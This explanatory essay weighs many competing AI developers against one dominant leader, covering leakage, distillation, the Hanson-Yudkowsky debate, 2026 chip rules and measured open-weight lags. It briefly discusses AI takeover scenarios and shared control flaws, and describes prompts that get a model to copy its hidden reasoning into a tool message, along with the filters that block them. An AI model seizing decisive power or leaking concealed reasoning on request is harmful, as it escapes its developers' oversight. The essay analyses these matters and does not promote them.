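# Many Competing AI Developers or One Leader: Effects on Safety and on the Plurality of Values

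## What is being compared, and what does the argument claim?

Governments, AI companies and philosophers disagree about whether the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) should be controlled by many organisations or by one. The question matters most for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything, because controlling it could bring more power than any company or state has ever had. One view is that many developers are better than one, and that the world will probably get many even without planning for it. On this view, AI capabilities spread gradually, imitators stay close behind the leader, and AI systems with different values mostly speed up the developments that those values have in common. The alternative is a single company, state or AI system with a lead that nobody can close.

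### One discovery, two outcomes

In *diffused development*, many developers hold AI systems of roughly comparable capability. Suppose a dozen laboratories in five countries have such systems, and one of them finds a way to train an equally good system at half the cost. Within a few months, two of its engineers work for a competitor, another laboratory has guessed the method from a conference talk, and a third has trained its own model on thousands of answers collected from the leader's. After a year, every laboratory uses the method, and a different one has found the next improvement. Customers who dislike one system's politics switch to another.

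Now suppose that the laboratory keeps the method to itself and sets its AI systems to work on AI research. Each generation of systems designs a better one, and after a year the rivals are so far behind that neither their products nor their governments' armies matter much. The laboratory, or a state that has taken it over, decides what everybody else may do. This situation has a *single leading actor*, meaning one company, state, coalition or AI system whose capability no rival can match. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, calls the two situations multipolar and unipolar and treats them as the ends of a spectrum, with a few nationalised AI projects in between.

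The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied two terms that help distinguish leading in AI from ruling the world. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world. A *singleton* is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom (2005) writes in *What is a Singleton?* that such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and would control matters such as taxation and territory.

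An actor might hold the advantage and never use it. For a few years after 1945, only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet no singleton formed. Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) notes that the United States mostly failed to press its advantage and let the Russians steal the designs. Members of Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's work disagreed over whether that lead was decisive (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014). One thought that the United States could have bombed its way to world domination. Another answered that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its army and industry to Germany, and would have survived losing a few cities too.

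Theft of that kind is one form of *leakage*, the flow of ideas, methods, staff, model outputs or weights from a leader to its rivals. (A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts; anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.) The engineers who changed employers in the example above took ideas with them in their heads. The laboratory that trained on the leader's answers used *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one.

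It is easy to confuse two measures of a lead. The *capability gap* is the difference in performance between leader and follower at one moment. The *lag* is the time the follower needs to reach the level the leader has now. The speed of progress links them. If capability, on whatever scale one trusts, doubles every T months for both sides, then a follower with a lag of L months faces a leader who is ahead by a factor of

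$$2^{L/T}$$

A developer with a six-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its followers if its capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. We therefore can't tell much from a six-month lag without knowing how fast the leader is improving.

### Five things that vary separately

People arguing about "many or one" often mix up the number of developers, the size of the gap between them, whether their models' weights are open, how much their systems' values differ, and how fast AI progresses. Each of these can change without the others changing. In its textbook, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, similarly treats speed, continuity, similarity of systems and concentration of power as separate features of a *takeoff*, the period when AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

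Whether AI development is diffused depends on how far ahead the leader is, as well as on how many developers there are. If the best of fifty developers is years ahead of the rest, development is not diffused. Releasing an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can add developers without narrowing that gap, because a leader can publish last year's model and keep this year's private. Two companies can also be equally advanced while both keep their work secret. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguishes openness about code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He argues that sharing algorithms narrows the gap because developers then differ mainly in computing power and data.

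People can agree about how fast and smoothly AI will progress and still disagree about whether one project will get far ahead of the rest. A takeoff is *local* if one project takes off alone and *global* if a whole economy takes off together. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* compares several writers' expectations. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, without a sudden jump and without any single project getting massively ahead. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also describes an explosion without a sudden jump, but in his version one project does get massively ahead.

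The number of developers is an especially poor guide to how much values differ. Twenty companies in ten countries could all download the same open-weight model, adjust it lightly and sell it under twenty names. They would count as twenty developers, but their systems would refuse the same requests and lean the same way on contested questions. If the original model had a flaw in its controls, all twenty systems might have it too, as Bostrom points out of AIs that share a template. Bostrom's definition of a singleton even covers the extreme case, in which all advanced cultures come to accept the same values. He counts them as one agency, even if none has conquered the others.

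A single developer can also serve many values. For example, a company with no serious rival might let a Catholic hospital, a trade union and a casino each set the aims of the systems it rents to them. A singleton could also accommodate many values. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, whose people pursue different goals, and imagines a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions and is otherwise nearly undetectable. But the hospital and the union have no way to keep the arrangement if the company changes its mind. In this debate, *value pluralism* means that many different values survive and have real influence on the future. (Philosophers also use the phrase for a different thesis, that there are several basic goods.) Values that survive by permission may not have that kind of influence.

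### The four premises

The case for diffused development rests on four claims:

1. Leakage and imitation keep the capability gaps between developers small.
2. A small gap does not let anyone dominate the others.
3. Actors of comparable strength with differing values mostly speed up the developments that they agree on.
4. The result is safer, and leaves more values standing, than one actor pulling ahead.

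If the gaps between developers grow large, it no longer matters whether a small gap is enough to win. If gaps stay small but a small one is enough, perhaps because a few weeks' head start lets the leader disable everybody else's computers, imitation comes too late to help. Whether a small gap is enough depends largely on the *offence-defence balance*, the cost of attacking compared with the cost of defending. The balance matters for safety even when nobody dominates. Bostrom gives the example of a microbe that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to guard against. If many independent actors can make it, one of them will probably release it eventually.

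The claim about agreement, the least familiar of the four, is that projects everyone wants advance much faster than contested ones, where opposing efforts largely cancel out. Suppose twelve actors of equal strength each have an AI system that spends half its effort on something they all want, such as better medicine, and half on a question that divides them, such as who should govern a border province. If each system's total effort is one unit, medicine receives six units. If seven actors push one way on the province and five push the other, the net effort there is only one unit.

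The arithmetic assumes that opposed efforts cancel without causing damage, and that each actor puts half its effort into the shared aim. The second assumption is doubtful. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers people who have both shared and idiosyncratic values but are individually most motivated by the idiosyncratic ones. Such people need to coordinate, through a government or voluntary deals, before much money goes to the things they all value a little.

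"Safer" in the last premise covers two problems that Bostrom treats separately. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The usual measure of success is *alignment*, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions that AI empowers to use it for the common good. Spreading AI widely might ease the political problem but make the control problem worse.

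The part of the premise about values also involves two dangers. The worry with one actor in charge is *lock-in*, a state in which one set of values or rulers can no longer be displaced. Many competitors raise the worry of *value drift*, a gradual change in the values that guide a system or a society, whether or not anyone chose it.

### Where the argument comes from

The dispute over the first two premises goes back to late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated them in a long series of blog posts, later collected in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" refers to an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly.

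Hanson began with a business plan for an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to keep improving them in secret until it can emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools for building better tools, and whose team in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Although Engelbart saw further than almost anyone, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without having displaced much. Hanson explained that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Applied to AI, this implies that growth would be spread across a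 whole economy of developers who trade with and copy one another. Hanson also listed the conditions that would widen or narrow the differences between those developers.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was the wrong precedent and pointed instead to human brains, which did take over the world. He attributed the difference to how prior gains compound and how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought a single self-improving AI system could run that loop alone. He also denied that a winner must be a tyrant, since a mind more powerful than any other might have perfectly benevolent values.

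Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage". In Grace's reading group, Christiano accepted that very fast change could give one project such an advantage, especially if it surprised the world, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI was exceptional. Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (AI Impacts, 2019) paraphrases a sceptical reply that Kokotajlo had often heard but did not find convincing. According to this reply, growth would be continuous and spread across many projects, as in the Industrial Revolution. Technology would move between projects through trade and theft, and coalitions would form against any leader.

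OpenAI was founded partly on the view that diffusion is also desirable. It launched on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges, encouraged its researchers to publish, and promised to share any patents with the world. Its announcement, as OpenAI (2015) now displays it, calls for AI to be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The original wording was more guarded, with "as is possible safely" in place of "as possible", according to the copies in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

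The journalist Steven Levy asked the two co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether open research would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered, in a passage Alexander reprints, that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones. He said many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor, but nothing could counteract one AI a billion times more powerful than everything else. Alexander replied that this works only if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control. He argued that if AI goes from the level of a cow to far beyond human in a month, publishing the research lets the most careless person in the world go ahead while careful developers are still testing.

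OpenAI later changed its wording. On a mission page, it promises to spread the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level ability) as widely as possible, but no longer the AI itself. The founders continued to fear a single winner. Fortune (2023) reported that when Musk introduced the rival company xAI in 2023, he warned against "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI". It also quoted Altman on the grievous harm that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead could do.

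### Fact and value

Whether leakage keeps gaps small and whether a small gap lets the leader dominate are factual questions. Nobody can yet observe the answers for superintelligence, but measured lags, economic models and military history all bear on them, and people with opposite politics should be able to reach the same estimates. What AI systems of comparable strength would do is also a factual question. Whether the results would be good is a value judgement, since a dozen actors can agree on something terrible. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses doubt that a large group of AIs would include any that care about people.

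The final comparison mixes the two kinds of question. The chance of catastrophe under each arrangement and the number of values that would keep some influence are factual questions, but how much danger to accept for more pluralism is a value judgment. Alexander wrote in 2015 that even a Google takeover of the world was not nearly as bad as the likely destruction of the human race. An example with invented numbers shows how this judgment can decide which arrangement is better. Suppose diffused development carries a 10% risk of extinction and no risk of permanent rule by one actor, while a single leading actor carries a 5% risk of extinction and a 50% risk of permanent rule. Someone who accepts these probabilities should prefer the single actor if they think permanent rule is less than a tenth as bad as extinction, and diffusion if they think it is worse than that.

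## Why would imitators catch up with a leading developer?

An imitator has less work to do than the leader. The leader has to run the experiments that fail as well as the ones that succeed, and an imitator that finds out which ones succeeded can skip the rest. How far this closes the gap depends on what the imitator obtains, how soon, and whether it has enough computing power to make use of it.

### How capability spreads

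The easiest way for imitators to catch up is to read published research. In 2017 eight Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models (AI systems that learn by predicting text), and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In 2020 OpenAI published measurements of how language models improve as their size, data and computing power grow. Any rival could use these measurements to estimate how much better a bigger model would perform.

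Papers leave out much of what makes training work, such as which data to throw away and what to do when a run goes wrong, but people who change firms take that knowledge with them. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by the end of 2023, most of them for other AI companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

Developers also use similar hardware and tools. Most buy their chips from Nvidia or rent them from a handful of cloud companies, and many write their training code with PyTorch, free software originally developed at Meta. When Nvidia sells a faster chip, the leader and the follower both gain if the follower is allowed to buy it.

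A follower can learn a lot just from knowing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept the training method and the full reasoning secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, along with its weights and a paper on how to train it. The release of o1 had shown other developers that this kind of training could work, which made a large budget for it less of a gamble.

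In distillation, a follower sends thousands or millions of questions to a stronger model, discards the answers that fail a check, and trains its own model to produce the rest. If the answers include the reasoning, the follower's model learns that as well as the results. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, distilled Claude without permission, generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

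Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in a joint advisory of September 2026. They name six Chinese companies and describe distillation as the core of their AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but these don't show how much of the Chinese models' performance came from copied answers. Some of the agencies' details are also unreliable. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. Both American models came out after that period, and months after R1 and V3. So we can be fairly confident that large-scale distillation happened, but much less confident that Chinese developers would be far behind without it.

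With an open-weight model, a follower needs no fraudulent accounts. It can download the model, adapt it and distil from it at will, which brings it up to whatever level the owner chose to release. (One of the models that the agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling, GPT-oss-20b, is an open-weight model from OpenAI.)

Imitators can steal what a leader has not released. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. An imitator who stole a leader's model weights would have that model at once, but would still lack the data, code and staff to build the next one.

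### What works against the imitators

A leader can try to slow imitators by keeping its methods secret. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, data or hardware, and cited competition as one reason. Secrecy about methods does little to prevent distillation, because a rival needs only the model's answers to train its own. The leader can keep those answers from rivals by using the model only in-house, but then the model earns nothing from customers.

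Computing power, or compute, is harder to copy than ideas. A follower that knows exactly how the leader trained its model still needs chips to train one, and additional chips to test its own ideas and serve users. A large enough difference in compute can therefore cancel the benefit of leaked ideas.

Advantages can also accumulate. The company with the best model attracts the most paying customers and uses their money to buy chips for the next model. If the leader's AI does a growing share of its research, a better model also speeds up work on its successor, and the leader can benefit before anyone outside the company has seen the model.

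### Hanson's factors

Hanson tried to list such forces in "Friendliness Factors", a November 2008 post. He imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and asked what determines how much better the best firm does than the second best, the average and the worst. The larger these differences are, the more competitors should worry that this round will be their last.

Hanson and Yudkowsky printed a list of fifteen factors that affect how far competitors spread apart. Hanson expected a larger spread in performance where competitors start with unequal resources, where winning once helps a firm win again, and where the first to grab a resource can easily defend it. He also expected a larger spread where competitors work for a long time before anyone measures their results, and where design is "lumpy", meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks, shared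 standards and dependence on one another's products narrow the spread. Legal barriers can stop competitors from sharing, while antitrust policy can stop a few from winning too much. Firms that own shares in each other mind less when another wins, and share more information. Where there are many niches, several competitors can survive even if one is better overall. The degree to which success depends on quality may also vary, and users may flock to one product whatever its quality.

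As more developers compete, the leader's margin over the second best shrinks, but its margin over the average developer grows. Suppose each developer's product gets a random score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. With four developers, the best product will score 80 on average, the second best 60 and the typical one 50. With nine, the best will average 90 and the second best 80, while the typical one stays at 50.

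Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added more. He said that competitors will differ more in performance if their systems are designed differently, and that they will share more information if they have the same values and expect smooth rewards instead of a single grand prize. He also listed factors that other people emphasise, such as binding agreements to divide the gains and outside efforts to limit any one competitor's power. But he put most weight on "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Hanson was not sure he understood the term, and he didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

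The main factors stand roughly as follows for AI in 2026:

| Factor | Usual effect on the leader's margin | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Narrows it | Strong through staff, papers and distillation, though leaders now hide more |
| Shared standards | Narrows it | Strong, since most developers use variants of one design and similar tools |
| Dependence on one another | Narrows it | Strong in the United States, where some developers rent compute from rivals |
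| Shares in each other | Encourages sharing | Present in part: Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic |
| Unequal resources | Widens it | Large between American and Chinese developers because of chip controls |
| Legal barriers | Widens it | Growing, through terms of service and export rules |
| Lumpy design | Widens it | Moderate, since a few ideas matter greatly but have spread quickly |
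| Cumulative advantage and recursivity | Widens it | Growing as developers use AI in their own research |

The factors that narrow the gaps between developers are strongest among the American leaders, who hire from one another and buy the same chips, while the factors that widen them affect Chinese developers most. Hanson's list therefore gives us reason to expect a close group of leaders, with followers whose distance behind them depends heavily on policy.

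Hanson also noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other on Earth, whereas far more competitors survived the arrival of farming and industry. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily, partly through shared standards, and thought this was a good sign.

### Deep insights or accumulated content

The dispute turned out to centre on how lumpy AI design is. In "Wrapping Up", posted on 7 December 2008, Hanson distinguished a system's architecture (its most important and least modular features) from its content (its many small, modular features). In a bank's software, for instance, the architecture is the way the system records accounts and keeps them consistent, and the content is the thousands of rules about fees and public holidays.

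Hanson pictured a large community of developers who follow common architectural standards, serve real customers and improve their systems mostly by adding content. The community as a whole might grow very fast, but one project could hardly get far ahead, because the others would share most of what it used. To break away, a project would need many architectural insights in close succession, each making the system just good enough to find the next. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, but Hanson thought even this would be nowhere near enough. In the AI research he had looked at, he had seen endless variations on a few recycled architectures, in systems "starved for content".

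Yudkowsky held in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) that intelligence is mostly architecture and architecture is mostly deep insights. He also doubted that AIs could trade content. Two AIs of different designs, each seeing an apple for the first time, would form their own concepts of it, in effect in different languages. A builder would find it easier to give a new system standard examples and let it learn everything from scratch than to translate another AI's concepts.

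In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson answered that almost every new technology first appears in a wide variety of styles and then converges on one, after which those who stick with odd standards tend to lose out. He argued that AI researchers neglected compatibility because they were more interested in writing papers than in building working systems. He suggested Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge in a form that computers can use, as a possible source of shared content.

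Large language models have since provided evidence for parts of both views. Hanson was right about convergence, as the spread of the transformer shows. He also correctly told Yudkowsky that a builder would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", as developers now do by training models on much of the internet.

But Hanson expected the wrong method. He called it "pure fantasy" that one could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Developers did something close to that when they trained a fairly simple general design on text, and it learned the common sense that Cyc's staff had tried to write down. Each developer still trains its large models on examples, as Yudkowsky expected, instead of buying ready-made modules of knowledge.

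Yudkowsky was wrong about how hard it would be for one AI to learn from another. Differently built models do have different internal "languages", so part of one model's weights can't be copied into another and be expected to work. Distillation avoids this problem by training one model on another's written output, which works because both can read and write English. Yudkowsky had also mocked the hope of building AI without understanding intelligence, but neural networks have succeeded even though their builders still understand little of what happens inside them.

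The record so far favours Hanson on whether one project can get far ahead, partly because deep insights have not stayed secret. Google published the transformer, which is about as close to a deep architectural insight as the field has had. An engineer can also carry a short, unpublished insight to a competitor in their head, which isn't possible with a mass of data and engineering detail. So the gaps between developers could stay small even if Yudkowsky is right that a few insights matter most. His scenario becomes more plausible if a leader's own AI finds many insights in quick succession and few people outside the company hear of them.

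Hanson maintained his position in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, arguing that intelligence depends on having many tools that are not fully general. He cited research that traces human culture and language to several modest improvements in the brain, without a clear difference in architecture.

Yudkowsky pointed out a limit to what Hanson's argument could show. He wrote that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of one another than that AIs as a group won't race ahead of humans.

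### A toy model of leakage

A simple equation shows how the opposing forces might balance. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *G* be the capability gap between one leader and one follower. The leader improves by *a* units a year and the follower, by its own efforts, by *b* units. Leakage closes the gap at a rate proportional to its size, since a follower who is far behind has more to copy. The constant *k* measures how strong the leakage is:

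$$\frac{dG}{dt} = (a - b) - kG$$

The gap stops changing when leakage exactly offsets the leader's faster pace, at

$$G^* = \frac{a-b}{k}$$

Suppose the leader improves by 12 units a year, the follower improves by 6 on its own, and *k* is 2. The gap then settles at (12 − 6)/2 = 3 units, because leakage adds another 6 units a year to the follower's progress and it keeps pace with the leader. At 12 units a year, covering 3 units takes three months, so the follower lags by three months.

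| Change | Leader's pace | Follower's own pace | *k* | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 2 | 3 units | 3 months |
| Leakage halves | 12 | 6 | 1 | 6 units | 6 months |
| Only the leader's pace doubles | 24 | 6 | 2 | 9 units | 4.5 months |
| Both paces double | 24 | 12 | 2 | 6 units | 3 months |
| Follower's own pace halves | 12 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 units | 4.5 months |
| Follower's own pace and leakage both halve | 12 | 3 | 1 | 9 units | 9 months |

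When only the leader's pace doubles, the gap triples but the lag grows by half. If each unit stands for one doubling of capability, the leader is 8 times as capable as the follower at a gap of 3 units and 512 times as capable at a gap of 9.

The settled lag is the gap divided by the leader's pace, which works out as

$$\frac{1}{k}\left(1-\frac{b}{a}\right)$$

The follower's lag behind the leader cannot exceed 1/*k* years, or six months when *k* is 2, however fast the leader goes. This limit holds even for a follower that discovers nothing itself and relies entirely on leaks. It is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that capabilities will stay spread among many developers.

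But this result depends on leakage growing in step with the gap. Suppose leaks can never give the follower more than 4 units a year, perhaps because it lacks the chips to train on everything it collects. If the leader still advances 12 units a year and the follower 6 on its own, the gap then grows by 2 units every year indefinitely. The leader could cause this by keeping its best models in-house, which leaves less for the follower to copy.

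In the model, if the follower steals the leader's weights once, the gap drops to zero but grows back to 1.9 of its usual 3 units after six months. This assumes that the theft doesn't also speed up the follower's own progress.

### Attempts to slow the flow

In 2026 American developers tried to reduce *k* by making distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that the company's defenses had cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported the same range as a 10- to 100-fold fall in the number of "reasoning tokens" extracted, tokens being the fragments of text that a model processes. Leakage to Chinese developers may have fallen less, because they keep what they have already collected and can turn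 to other companies' models, and Anthropic's estimate can hardly include harvesting that the company fails to detect.

OpenAI followed in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a report on defences that range from training the model to investigating whole campaigns. The software developer O'Shei (2026) describes how some of them work in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI hides the model's exact reasoning, so an attacker may ask the model to copy it into a message to an outside tool. A filter now scans those messages before they leave. If an attacker edits an earlier message and asks the model to spell out its earlier thoughts, the system drops the reasoning that came after the edit.

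In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also trained student models on coding and defensive security work. Those trained on the exact reasoning outperformed those trained only on summaries, which suggests that hiding the reasoning deprives imitators of something useful. O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong.

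The American security agencies recommend that companies share information about suspicious accounts, because distillers spread their requests over many providers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. A company that did this would sometimes give worse answers to customers it had wrongly suspected, and they wouldn't know why.

A delay at one Chinese company is some evidence that the defences work. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. Better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

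The US government meanwhile moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to computing power. These companies had been using advanced Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which let them avoid importing the hardware. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which took effect on 19 November 2026, blocks much of this access. Its stated purpose is to prevent companies from using remote access to get round the existing restrictions on chips (BIS, 2026).

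According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a regulatory measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100, released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Those already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also formally removes an export control category for AI model weights that the previous administration created in January 2025.

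American policy has changed direction over time. In January 2026 BIS made some sales to China easier, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. It stopped presuming that it would refuse a licence for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began judging applications case by case, under strict conditions.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects this gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This is a worst-case forecast from unnamed sources, and Moonshot may have reasons to overstate or understate the damage. If we read the forecast as a halving of the follower's own pace in the toy model, the lag rises from three months to four and a half. If distillation also becomes half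 as productive, the lag reaches nine months. Chips and distillation are connected, because a follower needs compute to train on the answers it collects. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also treats the two measures as a combined pressure.

A developer with limited access to chips also has more reason to find methods that need less computing power. Z.AI's source expected the chip rule to delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. The company instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If that is right and the details become known, American developers can copy the design in turn.

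## How far behind are the followers, and does the gap shrink?

Researchers' estimates for 2026 put the best open-weight models two to eight months behind the best closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Much of that range is due to the choice of test, and there is no clear sign that the overall lag is shrinking. Whether the gap in capability, rather than time, is shrinking depends on how one measures capability.

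Most studies compare open-weight models with closed ones because anyone can test an open-weight model, and because many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers. This comparison is only a rough measure of how far behind followers are, because Google and Meta are also followers whenever OpenAI or Anthropic is ahead, and Alibaba has kept some of its models closed.

### Measured lags

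In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted back from the day each major open-weight model's weights were released to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale.

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The lags at release were:

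| Model | Developer | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

These five lags show no trend. The three Chinese ones fall from 130 days to 64, but Llama was already about that close in 2024. The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until the next good open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, went from 64 days behind to 93 in a month.

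Averaging over many days avoids this problem. The research group Epoch AI did this for January to May 2026, using its own index of many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). For each day, it found the last time the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Between the two periods, the average gap on the index went from about 7 points to 8. The newer figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 11, so the lag may have grown a little or hardly at all.

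The lag in cybersecurity seems to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the older model GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 narrow tasks but nearly seven behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI treats the simulation as weaker evidence because it has few such networks to test on.

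The gap then seems to have stopped narrowing. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) judges that it has stayed about the same since July. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a person. Mozilla's curves put open-weight models 4.4 months behind. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the leader can handle tasks longer by a factor of

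$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

If the best closed model manages 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight one manages tasks of about 7 hours.

Mozilla also estimates that open-weight models are improving faster, with task length doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. That is a bold forecast to make from two fitted curves, especially since followers who rely on copying have less to copy as they get closer. Mozilla also advocates for open models, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla's technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy.

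### Why the tests disagree

A developer can make its model look closer to the leader by choosing the benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected for its own report, the model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

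CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public. On a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Anthropic's scored 60%. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. The eight-month figure is therefore probably a better guide to how these models handle unfamiliar problems.

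Benchmarks also go out of date. Developers work on a popular benchmark until most good models get nearly everything right, and then the scores no longer separate them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, therefore splits the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out tasks. It tests each era's models on benchmarks from that era. In each era, a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new method, and the others work out what it did and close the gap. The time open-weight models take to match an era's first closed model has halved with each new era.

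This finding is compatible with a steady lag. By the time an open-weight model matches the first closed model of an era, the leader may have released two better ones. There have been only three eras, and where each begins is a matter of judgement. But if the gap moves in cycles, a measurement taken late in an era will make followers look closer than they will be when the next era starts.

The clearest evidence that the gap is shrinking comes from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that the leader's margin over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader, close enough to win at least 36% of comparisons with it, grew 2.4-fold. For each additional 10 points a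 developer was behind in a category such as coding, its new models also tended to gain an extra 4.8 points there.

However, voters can separate two models only if they can tell which answer is better. Both models may answer an everyday question well even if one is much better at a long programming job. Some of the narrowing on LM Arena may therefore reflect the limits of the voters and their questions.

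### Gaps among the closed leaders

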